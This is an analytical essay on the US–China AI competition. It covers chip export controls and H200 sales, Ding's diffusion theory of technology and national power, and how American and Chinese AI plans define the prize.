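CSIS describes American policy as building more compute at home while keeping chips from China. Keeping chips from China can work quickly because the world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, if the United States held 72% of the stock and then stopped buying, its share would fall to about 22% within a year. A country therefore keeps its lead in compute only while it keeps adding new chips, and blocking a rival's new chips hurts the rival almost at once.

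Washington restricted China's access to the most advanced chipmaking equipment in 2018 and to AI chips in 2022. Nvidia slightly altered its chips to fit the 2022 limits and kept selling to China, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for Huawei through a proxy company. Heim blames these and other lapses on slow enforcement, but still thinks the controls have held China back.

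The equipment controls matter because they limit China's ability to make substitutes for the chips it can't buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is far more optimistic about Chinese production, and suggests that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of dies a year if they made nothing else. But a die needs fast memory attached to be a useful AI chip, and Epoch sees memory as Huawei's bottleneck. Epoch's lower estimate looks more plausible for now, though a breakthrough in Chinese memory would change that.

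#### Selling to China

The Trump administration loosened the controls in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government collecting a 25% tariff. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Supporters of sales say these chips are at least a generation out of date, and that it is better to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software than to push them towards Huawei's. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* explains this reasoning but argues that the controls work.

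Opponents of selling chips to China answer that Chinese chipmakers can't yet make enough to replace American chips, so each American chip sold there adds to China's stock. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also argues that Beijing will reserve customers for Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington sells. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that chip production had become the limit on how fast anyone could build data centres, so a chip sent to China is one that an American buyer can't have.

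Events in 2026 mostly support IFP's prediction. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that American officials approved 879,868 chips for China out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. But Beijing held back most deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). The H200 has about the same rated speed as the H100, so those chips would have enlarged China's stock by about 30%. Beijing's behaviour is hard to explain if it thinks today's compute is the prize, but makes more sense if it values a chip industry that Washington can't cut off.

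Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without saying why. The US government still barred Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

#### Selling to third countries

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as Chinese demand moved there. Some of the hardware may then have gone on to China. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

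A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre rents more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exemption for American buyers, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. ChinaTalk's discussion notes an obvious gap: Chinese companies might rent chips inside the United States.

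The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign of a split within the government over whether to act at all.

Supporters of selling chips freely to third countries argue that these countries will build on somebody's technology, and Washington would like it to be American. Opponents argue that some of the computing power ends up serving China. For now, restricting sales seems to cost Nvidia little. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the next year, but that Nvidia's interim chief executive expected no effect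 on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. Her reply fits CNAS's view that chips are scarce, and it would no longer hold if they became plentiful.

### Efficiency, electricity and idle chips

A country short of chips can compensate with better algorithms that need fewer of them, developed partly by training on the outputs of American models. The USCC, which had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, raised a version of this objection in *Two Loops* (2026). It argued that open-weight models reduce the compute that factories need to use AI, that the factories produce data that improve the models, and that chip controls do little to interrupt this cycle.

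Defenders of the compute view can reply that efficiency helps whoever has more chips. If American companies adopted the Chinese method in the earlier example, as they could fairly easily when Chinese developers publish their models, their lead in agents would go back from 3.3-fold to tenfold. This argument is weaker where demand has a ceiling. If 500,000 chips could run every inspection and scheduling system that Chinese factories found worth having, another nine million would add little there. China doesn't seem to be near such a ceiling. Its token use has soared, and *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT at the Bank of Finland, still described compute there as scarce.

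In the market commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan predicts that energy will decide the contest. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, Heffernan writes. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together and using far more power. Heffernan also cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

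Power and chips are both necessary, so whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

chips running = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

Suppose the United States owns 10 million chips that need 1.5 kilowatts each, but has only 12 of the 15 gigawatts needed to run them all. It can run 8 million. China owns 1 million chips that need 3 kilowatts each and has 30 gigawatts, so it can run them all with 27 gigawatts to spare. The power shortage cuts the American lead from tenfold to eightfold, but China gains nothing from its spare power without more chips. By Heffernan's own estimate, the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. Electricity could decide the contest later if China's chip supply grew several times over while American projects waited for grid connections.

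Chips don't help a country while they sit unused, as some of China's do. But in the agent example, the United States would lose its 3.3-fold lead only if it left 70% of its chips idle while China used all of its own. That seems unlikely while chips are the bottleneck, and owners of spare chips can cut prices, rent them abroad or use them for training.

A harder objection to answer is that the chips may be busy with work of little value. A chip that drafts reports nobody reads still counts as fully used. Heim seems to accept this, because he says America's real advantage is the ability "to deploy and integrate AI in the economy at scale". Chips limit how many agents a country can run, but its firms, hospitals and agencies have to find useful work for those agents.

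## The case that economy-wide use decides national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied the industrial revolutions of the past 250 years and concluded that the countries that gained most were those that put new technologies to use across their whole economies, even when rivals invented more. He developed this argument in his Oxford thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers* (2021), and then in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the book has drawn attention from Microsoft and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister.

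Ding claims less than the book's title suggests. He asks how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made the British economy more productive than others. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was not trying to explain everything that made Britain a great power. Showing that a productive economy makes a state powerful takes a further argument, part of which he made in a separate paper on military power.

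### Two theories of technology and power

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the view that great powers rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, such as steel, chemicals, cars and semiconductors. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, who wrote that great powers had become hegemons through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". According to the theory, the dominant country sells what nobody else can make, collects monopoly profits, and grows faster than its rivals until they learn to copy it.

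Ding also thinks technological revolutions can reorder the great powers, but he disagrees about how. He compares the two theories on four points.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, before rivals can copy | Late, often decades after the invention |
| Which phase gives the advantage | Innovation | Diffusion |
| Breadth of growth | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
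| Which institutions help | Those that train top researchers and keep inventions at home | Those that teach many people to apply the technology |

The gains from a general-purpose technology come late because people first have to change a great deal around it. A single steam engine once drove every machine in a factory through shafts and belts. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the main gains came only after factories gave each machine its own motor. That took better machines and electrical equipment as well as new factory layouts.

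Widespread use matters because even a highly successful industry is a small part of an economy. If a country doubles productivity in an industry that makes up 2% of its output, total output rises by about 2%. If it raises productivity by only 10% in industries that make up 60% of its output, total output rises by 6%.

An example with invented numbers shows why Ding thinks the advantage comes from diffusion. Suppose country A gets a new technology six months before country B, but A needs 30 years to spread it through its economy at a steady rate and B needs 20. When B starts, A has covered 1.7% of its economy. B catches up a year later, and when B finishes, A has covered about two-thirds of its economy.

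Ding thinks B is faster because of its skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology. A small number of brilliant people can invent a machine, but every industry needs its own engineers to adapt it. The knowledge also has to be standardized enough to teach to people of ordinary talent, which is why new engineering disciplines have tended to develop after each general-purpose technology appeared. The schools have changed a lot over time, from the night lectures of Britain's mechanics' institutes to the computer science degrees of the late twentieth century. Ding mentions both in his reply to four reviews in the journal Asia Policy, published together as *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

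Ding makes skill infrastructure his key variable partly because he thinks no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself. Foreigners can buy a dynamo (an early electric generator) or read about how it works, but they can't easily acquire a generation of engineers. Countries with similar access to inventions can therefore end up with very different results.

### Germany's dyes and America's machine tools

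The Second Industrial Revolution, in the decades before the First World War, is the clearest test of the theory because one country dominated a famous new industry while another country became the most productive economy.

Germany had some of the world's best chemists, and by Ding's figures its firms made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs in 1913. According to leading-sector theory, this strength should have helped make Germany the world's most productive economy, but the United States took that place instead. Americans did less to invent new chemicals, but Wei and Solingen, two of the reviewers, note that the United States used basic chemical processes on a large scale in many industries.

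Ding gives the main role to machine tools, the machines that cut, drill and shape metal. With them a factory could make parts so nearly identical that any one would fit any copy of the product, and workers no longer had to file each part by hand. The same tools could make guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Ding reports that the number of American workers who might use machine tools grew from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. That is roughly a 16-fold rise, in a period when the population only quadrupled. (These were potential users. The count shows how many jobs machine tools could reach, and not how many workers had one.)

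Electricity also spread further in the United States, where output per head in 1912 was more than double Germany's. But it took about five decades to have a large effect on productivity. The first dynamos for industry appeared in the 1870s, and according to Ding and Dafoe, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899. By 1919 they supplied 55%, and the full effect on manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s. This was too late to explain how the United States pulled ahead before the war, so machine tools fit the timing better.

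The evidence from electrification is less clear than the totals per head suggest. Ding and Dafoe mention in a footnote that German factories switched to electric power about as fast as American ones. Electricity's share of German factory power rose from 20% in 1907 to 76% in 1933, but Germany remained less productive because it used the new systems less efficiently. That fits Ding's view that depth of use matters, but it also means that counting motors in German factories would not have revealed the problem. Ding and Dafoe also cite a study of five industrial countries by Ristuccia and Solomou, which questioned whether electrification had raised productivity much at all. They answer with a newer study by Sergio Petralia, which used patents to measure active adoption and did find a general boost.

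Ding has changed his account of the German case. In his 2021 thesis he described both America and Germany as overtaking Britain, but in later work he credits only the United States with taking the lead. The change makes sense if productivity is the test, since Germany had more people than Britain and could produce more in total while producing less per person. If national power is measured by total output, though, Germany's rise looks more like a success, and its chemical industry looks less like a dead end.

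### Britain, Japan and a test across countries

Britain's cotton industry is the classic leading sector of the First Industrial Revolution. Its output soared after the invention of two spinning machines, the spinning jenny and the water frame. But textiles account for only a small part of the later rise in British productivity and income per head, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's 2024 review for the IMF's magazine. Ding attributes that rise to the spread of machinery and the factory system across many industries. According to Drezner's summary of Ding's book, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

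Ding uses Japan as a case where the change that leading-sector theory predicts never came. By the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. But computers spread more widely and quickly in the United States, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s while Japan stagnated. Seow, a Harvard historian who also reviewed the book, writes that the weak point was services, where computers did not change Japanese work deeply enough to raise productivity across the economy.

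According to Wei and Solingen, one chapter of Ding's book tests whether the pattern holds beyond the great powers by examining skill infrastructure in software engineering and the spread of computers across a larger set of countries. This is a sensible test of the link between skills and use, but it offers little evidence about the link between use and national power, because most countries never come close to being the leading economy. That link still depends on the three historical cases. Rich countries also tend to have both more programmers and more computers, which makes it hard to tell how much the programmers contributed to the spread of computers.

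### From productivity to military power

Ding and Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, extended the argument to armed forces by studying how militaries adopted electricity. They chose electricity because almost everyone agrees it is a general-purpose technology and because people often compare AI with it.

Electricity changed war through many applications. Warships used searchlights against night attacks and telegraphs to pass on orders. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet had a system that let one director aim and fire all the big guns together. Radio let commanders coordinate whole fleets and let the British track German submarines by intercepting their messages. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s had instead expected electric rays that would destroy armies. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who led much of his navy's electrical work,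 wrote that radio had no military use.

Electricity also helped armed forces indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end of the war its factories were making 30,000 a year. The United States built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe attribute much of this output to electrified mass production. They also cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively across hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987.

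Both effects took decades. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to make it part of normal operations, largely because senior officers feared that it would let people on land interfere with their command. Radar relied on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz demonstrated in 1888, but became important only in the Second World War.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that armed forces gain most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Russia is their main example. The Russian navy was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but Russia's electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces never took full advantage of electrification in the period. They contrast this with the submarine, which had few civilian uses and went from novelty to standard equipment much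 faster. By 1913 all the leading navies had large numbers of submarines.

This contradicts a common expectation that commercial AI will make military power more equal. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, suggested in 2018 that if civilian firms drive AI development, the technology may spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gap between them. Drezner had made a similar claim about general-purpose technologies in general. Ding and Dafoe answer that an army cannot electrify itself by buying one dynamo. Similarly, an army that downloads an open-weight model still needs the people, data and suppliers to use it in thousands of jobs.

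The comparison with submarines also shows the argument's weakest point for AI, which is that some uses of a general-purpose technology are narrow and quick to take effect. AI hacking might be one of these, like the submarine, while AI in logistics and arms factories spreads broadly and slowly, like electricity. Nobody ever built the electric death ray, but physicists did produce a war-winning weapon, the atomic bomb, in 1945, so one set of failed predictions about superweapons is only mild evidence against the next.

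### A version that keeps the frontier

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND argued in *The Real AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that both the spread of AI and progress at the frontier matter. Their summary, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, lists five races between the United States and China. The countries compete to innovate, to bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into their economies, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid.

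Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation and a much less secure position in the other parts of the AI race. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run around the clock without human workers. The American government is slow to buy new models, and its security agencies don't get early access to them. American companies also invest mostly in wealthy partner countries, which leaves China free to offer cheaper systems to poorer ones. They warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the wider race.

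Kahl and Mitre disagree with Ding on policy. Ding thinks Washington worries too much about innovations leaking to China. Kahl and Mitre want strict export controls and better security at American laboratories, as well as tax credits for AI in factories and retraining for workers who lose their jobs. Their position makes sense if leading at the frontier matters but isn't decisive, which seems right given how quickly cyber capability has improved. They don't say how to choose when these aims conflict, such as when a government must decide whether to use scarce chips to train better models or to run existing ones for industry. In January 2026, Kahl put still less weight on frontier models, writing in Foreign Affairs that America's biggest advantage was in compute rather than models.

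### Other explanations for the same history

Population size, as well as skill infrastructure, could explain which countries rose. Kang, who studies international relations at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan failed mainly because it was too small. He puts its population in the 1990s at 130 million against 350 million Americans, so Japan would have needed almost three times the American output per person to match the American economy. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, so Japan needed about twice the American level, which was still out of reach. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match the American economy with a quarter of American output per person. On this view, Japan's failure is weak evidence about China's chances.

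Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large, poor country has to spend much of its income on welfare and domestic security. He prefers Beckley's measure, which combines GDP with GDP per person, and argues that Japan was a serious challenger by this standard. He writes that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%.

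Those two figures are inconsistent, since a country with half the population and 85% of the output per person would have an economy about 43% as large. The higher figure is probably due to the strong yen of the time, which inflated Japan's total GDP in dollars. Ding's argument still works with the lower one. Multiplying total output by output per person, as Beckley's measure does, puts Japan at about 0.36 of the American level. China would score only 0.25 at the point where Kang thinks it catches up, with an equal total and a quarter of the output per person. How much this difference matters depends on what a country wants power for. A government with an economy as large as America's could build as many warships, even if its citizens earned much less.

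Kang's second explanation is that Japan became complacent. Its economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, and he calculates that ordinary growth of 3% would have made it nearly twice as large. He blames an unwillingness to reform, which he thinks explains more about Japan than any difference in how technology spread. Ding's reply doesn't address this, but the two explanations may be compatible, because a country that avoids painful reforms will probably also avoid reorganising its banks and shops around computers. If so, skills may matter less than Ding thinks, and a government's willingness to disrupt existing businesses may matter more.

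Wei and Solingen object that Ding never says exactly which institutions make for good skill infrastructure, so he risks seeing that technology spread in the winning countries and concluding that they must have had the right ones. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify them. He answers that these institutions still do the same job, though their form has changed, and suggests that decentralised systems of education and research may respond faster when industry needs new skills. Until someone tests that hypothesis, the cross-country chapter on software skills is the theory's best protection against circular reasoning.

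### Whether governments could use the theory

Drezner finds Ding's history persuasive but doubts that it helps with planning. He argues that people can only be sure which technologies are general-purpose after the fact. If green energy ends up more widely used than AI, a country that trained millions of AI engineers will have prepared for the wrong revolution. Ding replies that researchers have some ways of telling early. Petralia, for example, counts how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. A method like this could give a reasonable early signal about AI, because AI already turns up in so many fields. It would be less useful for predicting the size of the eventual effect.

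Drezner next objects that if a country's rise starts decades before it shows in the statistics, few politicians will have a reason to act, and even an excellent foreign policy can't save a leading power whose rival is already spreading the technology faster. Ding points to the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law that subsidised chipmaking, as a long-term investment that politicians did make, although he adds that the government has to carry them out in full. He also thinks leaders can learn from the theory what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

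Drezner thinks the book leaves out politics. New technology creates losers as well as winners, and Ding says little about the losers. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes block diffusion on purpose, as they say the Trump administration and Congress have done with renewable energy. Ding agrees that the politics needs more work, and he suggests why governments may neglect diffusion. Subsidies for one industry benefit a few firms that will lobby for them, while better technical training benefits millions of people who mostly won't lobby for it. This seems a good explanation of why leading-sector policies stay popular even if Ding is right about history. It also makes the theory harder to put into practice, since the countries that most need better training may be the ones whose politics prevent it.

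Ding responds to the wider complaint by saying that his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the great powers, and that policymakers can do theirs. That is a fair defence of the book, but it leaves a gap for anyone who wants to use the theory to win an AI race.

Seow asks who decides what counts as diffusion. Governments choose what to measure and often overstate how well their systems work, and a technology that looks widespread to a ministry may be patchy or broken in practice. He recalls a story by the Russian writer Nikolai Leskov in which craftsmen fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea. Everyone admires the work, but the flea can no longer dance. Ding groups this question with Drezner's and answers with the same patent measures, which track where inventors mention a technology rather than whether anyone uses it well. Seow's worry also applies to official counts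 of AI users and tokens. Ding's comparison of the two countries finds China weaker at spreading technology than its reputation for innovation suggests, but this finding also depends on which measures he chose.

### Whether AI will behave like electricity

Only three cases support the main claim, and in all of them the country that came out ahead was a strong inventor as well as a strong user. Britain invented the spinning machines and used them in its factories. The United States invented the transistor, at Bell Labs, and used computers widely in its offices. Germany and Japan do show that dominating new industries isn't enough, and Wei and Solingen think Japan in particular is evidence against the suggestion that early monopolists simply spread technology better. None of the cases shows that a country can fall well behind in invention and still come out ahead. The United States of the late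 nineteenth century comes closest, because it trailed Germany in chemistry, but it had plenty of inventors in other fields.

Ding's winners also had fairly free access to other countries' inventions. A British manufacturer in 1900 could buy American machine tools without interference from Washington. Chinese companies today can't legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, and skilled engineers won't fully make up for a shortage of compute. Wei and Solingen argue that Ding pays too little attention to the international system, including supply chains and dependence on foreign platforms, and Ding doesn't address this in his reply.

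How much a lead matters also depends on how fast AI spreads. In the earlier example, country A's six-month lead let it reach 1.7% of its economy before B began. Suppose that AI spreads ten times as fast, so that A needs three years instead of 30 and B needs two instead of 20. A now covers 17% of its economy before B starts, although B still catches up a year later. A short lead therefore matters very little if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and a good deal if it spreads ten times as fast. Faster diffusion would help Ding answer Drezner, because it would make the theory more useful to politicians, who could hope to see results while in office. But it would also weaken the historical reason for thinking that being first doesn't matter.

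A deeper difference is that AI might do some of the spreading itself. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication could drive diffusion. Ding doesn't answer this either, though the question is central to his theory. Electric motors could not redesign the factories they went into, so that work needed engineers. An AI agent that can study how an insurer handles claims and write the software to change it does part of the engineers' job. If agents become good at this, a country could spread AI quickly with far fewer skilled people.

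Some of the old obstacles would remain even with better models. The captains who resisted radio understood it well enough, but it threatened their authority. Hospitals, courts and unions may have similar reasons to resist AI. Physical industries would still have to install new machines.

Recursive self-improvement would be a larger break with the past. Computers are a partial precedent, since engineers have long used them to design better chips, which led to decades of rapid but fairly steady progress that many countries shared. But an AI system that could do all the research by itself would be new, and we can't infer from three industrial revolutions how a country's lead in such systems would turn out.

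Compute may matter more to Ding's argument than he allows. One of his measures of American success is electricity output per head, which measures how much power a country could supply, not how people used it. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, where the United States is far ahead. If AI agents learn to fit AI into each industry, the country that can run the most agents would probably spread AI fastest, and Heim and Ding would be describing much the same race.

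## What Washington and Beijing say they are competing for, at home and abroad

The United States and China have each written plans that cover better models, more computing power, wider use at home and more users abroad, but they stress different things. President Trump talks about a single winner, while Beijing's numerical targets are for how widely people use AI.

### Washington's plan and Trump's single winner

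The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. On its web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House calls the contest "a race to achieve global dominance". In the plan's introduction, quoted in ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up*, officials argue that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. This describes a contest for share, in which a country with a smaller ecosystem still gains something. But in the next sentence they compare AI to the space race, which had one winner.

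Much of the plan is also about competing for a share of AI use. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), collected in AGORA, a database of AI laws, opens with a demand that America have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and also lead in applying them. Officials thought slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, was a bigger obstacle than a lack of models or tools. They cited health care as an example of a slow sector and blamed distrust, complicated rules and a lack of standards.

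Several of their remedies are close to what Ding would recommend. They proposed places where companies could test AI with regulators' help, AI training for workers and apprentices, and studies of how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. They also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American and rival security services had adopted AI, so they thought a country could fall behind in adoption.

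Trump has described the race more simply. In July 2026 he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. In September, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, he answered that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Later that month he said at the White House that the race would have only a winner and a loser, and perhaps no second place, according to *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Prime.

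These remarks suggest a race in which only first place counts, but Trump didn't say what the winner would get or how anyone would know the race was over. He was also resisting calls for AI companies to slow down, and any delay looks very risky in such a race.

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Trump said he would rather not combine American and Chinese work on AI, because a country in the lead doesn't open itself up to the other side. *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports that he also accused Beijing of wanting to halt American progress. His remarks are consistent with believing in a decisive threshold, but also with only wanting American companies to keep selling better products than Chinese ones.

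On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal programmes have begun using "Super Intelligence" or "SI". An American official who says the country leads in super intelligence may therefore mean only that it has good chatbots and many data centres, which is far short of the superintelligence Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks had in mind.

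### Beijing's targets for use

In August 2025, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. It told provinces and ministries to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and the whole country to have moved to an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

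Ding would also approve of much of this. The State Council wants factories to use AI in design, testing and production, and farmers to use it to breed crops and run machinery. It wants industries to teach AI skills to all their staff, and schools to teach AI at every level. It also asks for stronger models, better Chinese chips and faster scientific discovery. But AGI is not among its goals for 2027, 2030 or 2035.

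In March 2026 China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the country's priorities up to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a discussion among specialists published by Stanford, notes that this is the first such plan since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip sales. *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, by the business intelligence company Strider, reports that the plan includes AI Plus. The plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In the same article, the researcher Meicen Sun says that five years earlier Chinese science officials still thought of themselves as catching up with America.

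Some of the plan's aims fit leading-sector theory better than Ding's theory. According to Brookings, the planners chose "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that AI controls, as a target industry. State media expect China's AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) under the plan, according to China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan*. China could reach that figure by selling many robots and AI services without making its shops, farms and hospitals much more productive.

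| Prize | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable AI | The "most powerful" systems; Trump speaks of one winner | Stronger models, with AGI absent from the dated goals |
| Compute | Faster permits for data centres, a larger grid, chip factories at home | Chinese chips, very large clusters, a national computing network |
| Use at home | Testing sites, training and standards, without a percentage target | 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
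| Users abroad | Packages of American hardware, models and software | Open-source models and help for poorer countries |

### What "penetration" leaves open

The State Council did not explain what its 70% target is a percentage of. It could be people, households, firms or devices. The target also combines agents, which are software, with devices such as connected cars, AI phones, robots, home appliances and smart watches, so it is unclear whether someone who owns an AI phone but has never used an agent would count.

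English versions of the policy don't clear this up. Georgetown University's CSET translated the 2027 target as a "penetration rate" and the 2030 one as an "adoption rate". Geopolitechs, a website that covers Chinese technology policy, calls the 2027 figure a "usage rate" and interprets the target to mean that AI will be a daily necessity for more than 70% of people, as mobile payments became a few years ago.

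The choice of measure could make a large difference. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and 50 firms. If 700 adults own a phone with an AI assistant, 250 of them use the assistant in a given week, and five firms use agents in their work, penetration is 70% by ownership, 25% by weekly use and 10% by firms. The town has met the 2027 target by ownership but is far short of it by the other two measures.

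Routine phone replacement could also meet the target by the first of these counts. If people replace their phones every four years and every new phone has AI built in, 75% of the phones in use will have it after three years, even if no buyer wanted it. This kind of adoption would involve very little of the reorganisation that Ding thinks produces the gains. Officials who have to report progress will probably prefer whichever count is highest, which is the problem Seow raised about governments measuring their own success.

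Beijing can use even a vague target to show thousands of local officials that it wants to see AI in use, and some of them will presumably find good uses for it. But Beijing could announce in 2027 that it had reached 70%, and outsiders would learn little about how much AI had changed the economy.

### Why foreign users might be the prize

Foreign customers help pay for AI development. A frontier model costs the same to train whether ten million people use it or a billion, so companies that sell worldwide can spread the cost over more customers and spend more on the next model. Widely used technology also tends to become the standard. If most programmers write their software for one company's chips, a rival has to offer chips that run the same software or persuade the programmers to rewrite it.

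Governments also want other countries to depend on their technology, or at least not to depend on a rival's. In an article for Singapore's Straits Times, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, Lim and Wen (2026) describe a contest over whose technology the world runs on, who sets the rules and who gains leverage over the countries that rely on it. A supplier could raise its prices, or its government could order it to cut off a customer. In the Action Plan, American officials said that exporting AI would keep America's allies from becoming dependent on rivals.

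In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI. Its aim, as quoted by CyberScoop, is to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. The Commerce Department invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that they submitted 78 proposals.

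In November 2026 the department chose the first 33 groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Buyers of Salesforce's package, for example, would get AI agents running on its cloud system, with a mix of its own and other companies' models. The chosen groups get faster export reviews, priority referrals for federal financing and help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments. The department also planned to take applications from 30 November for single deals, which need not include the whole package.

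The Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules on the day it named the 33 groups, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report from the Chinese technology site ITHome. Exporters now need a licence for some countries that are natural customers for these packages, such as Indonesia and Brazil, so the faster reviews may be more valuable than they first appear.

The list shows what Washington wants to sell rather than actual sales. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that the chosen groups receive government support but no contract. Months earlier, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had urged the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy rather than merely approve deals that companies would make anyway.

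Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes a different criticism in its title. A government that hopes to build its own AI industry may well dislike being only a customer, but many governments will have to buy from somebody. Chatham House expects the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" and France's projects together to supply perhaps 2% of the world's compute in 2027.

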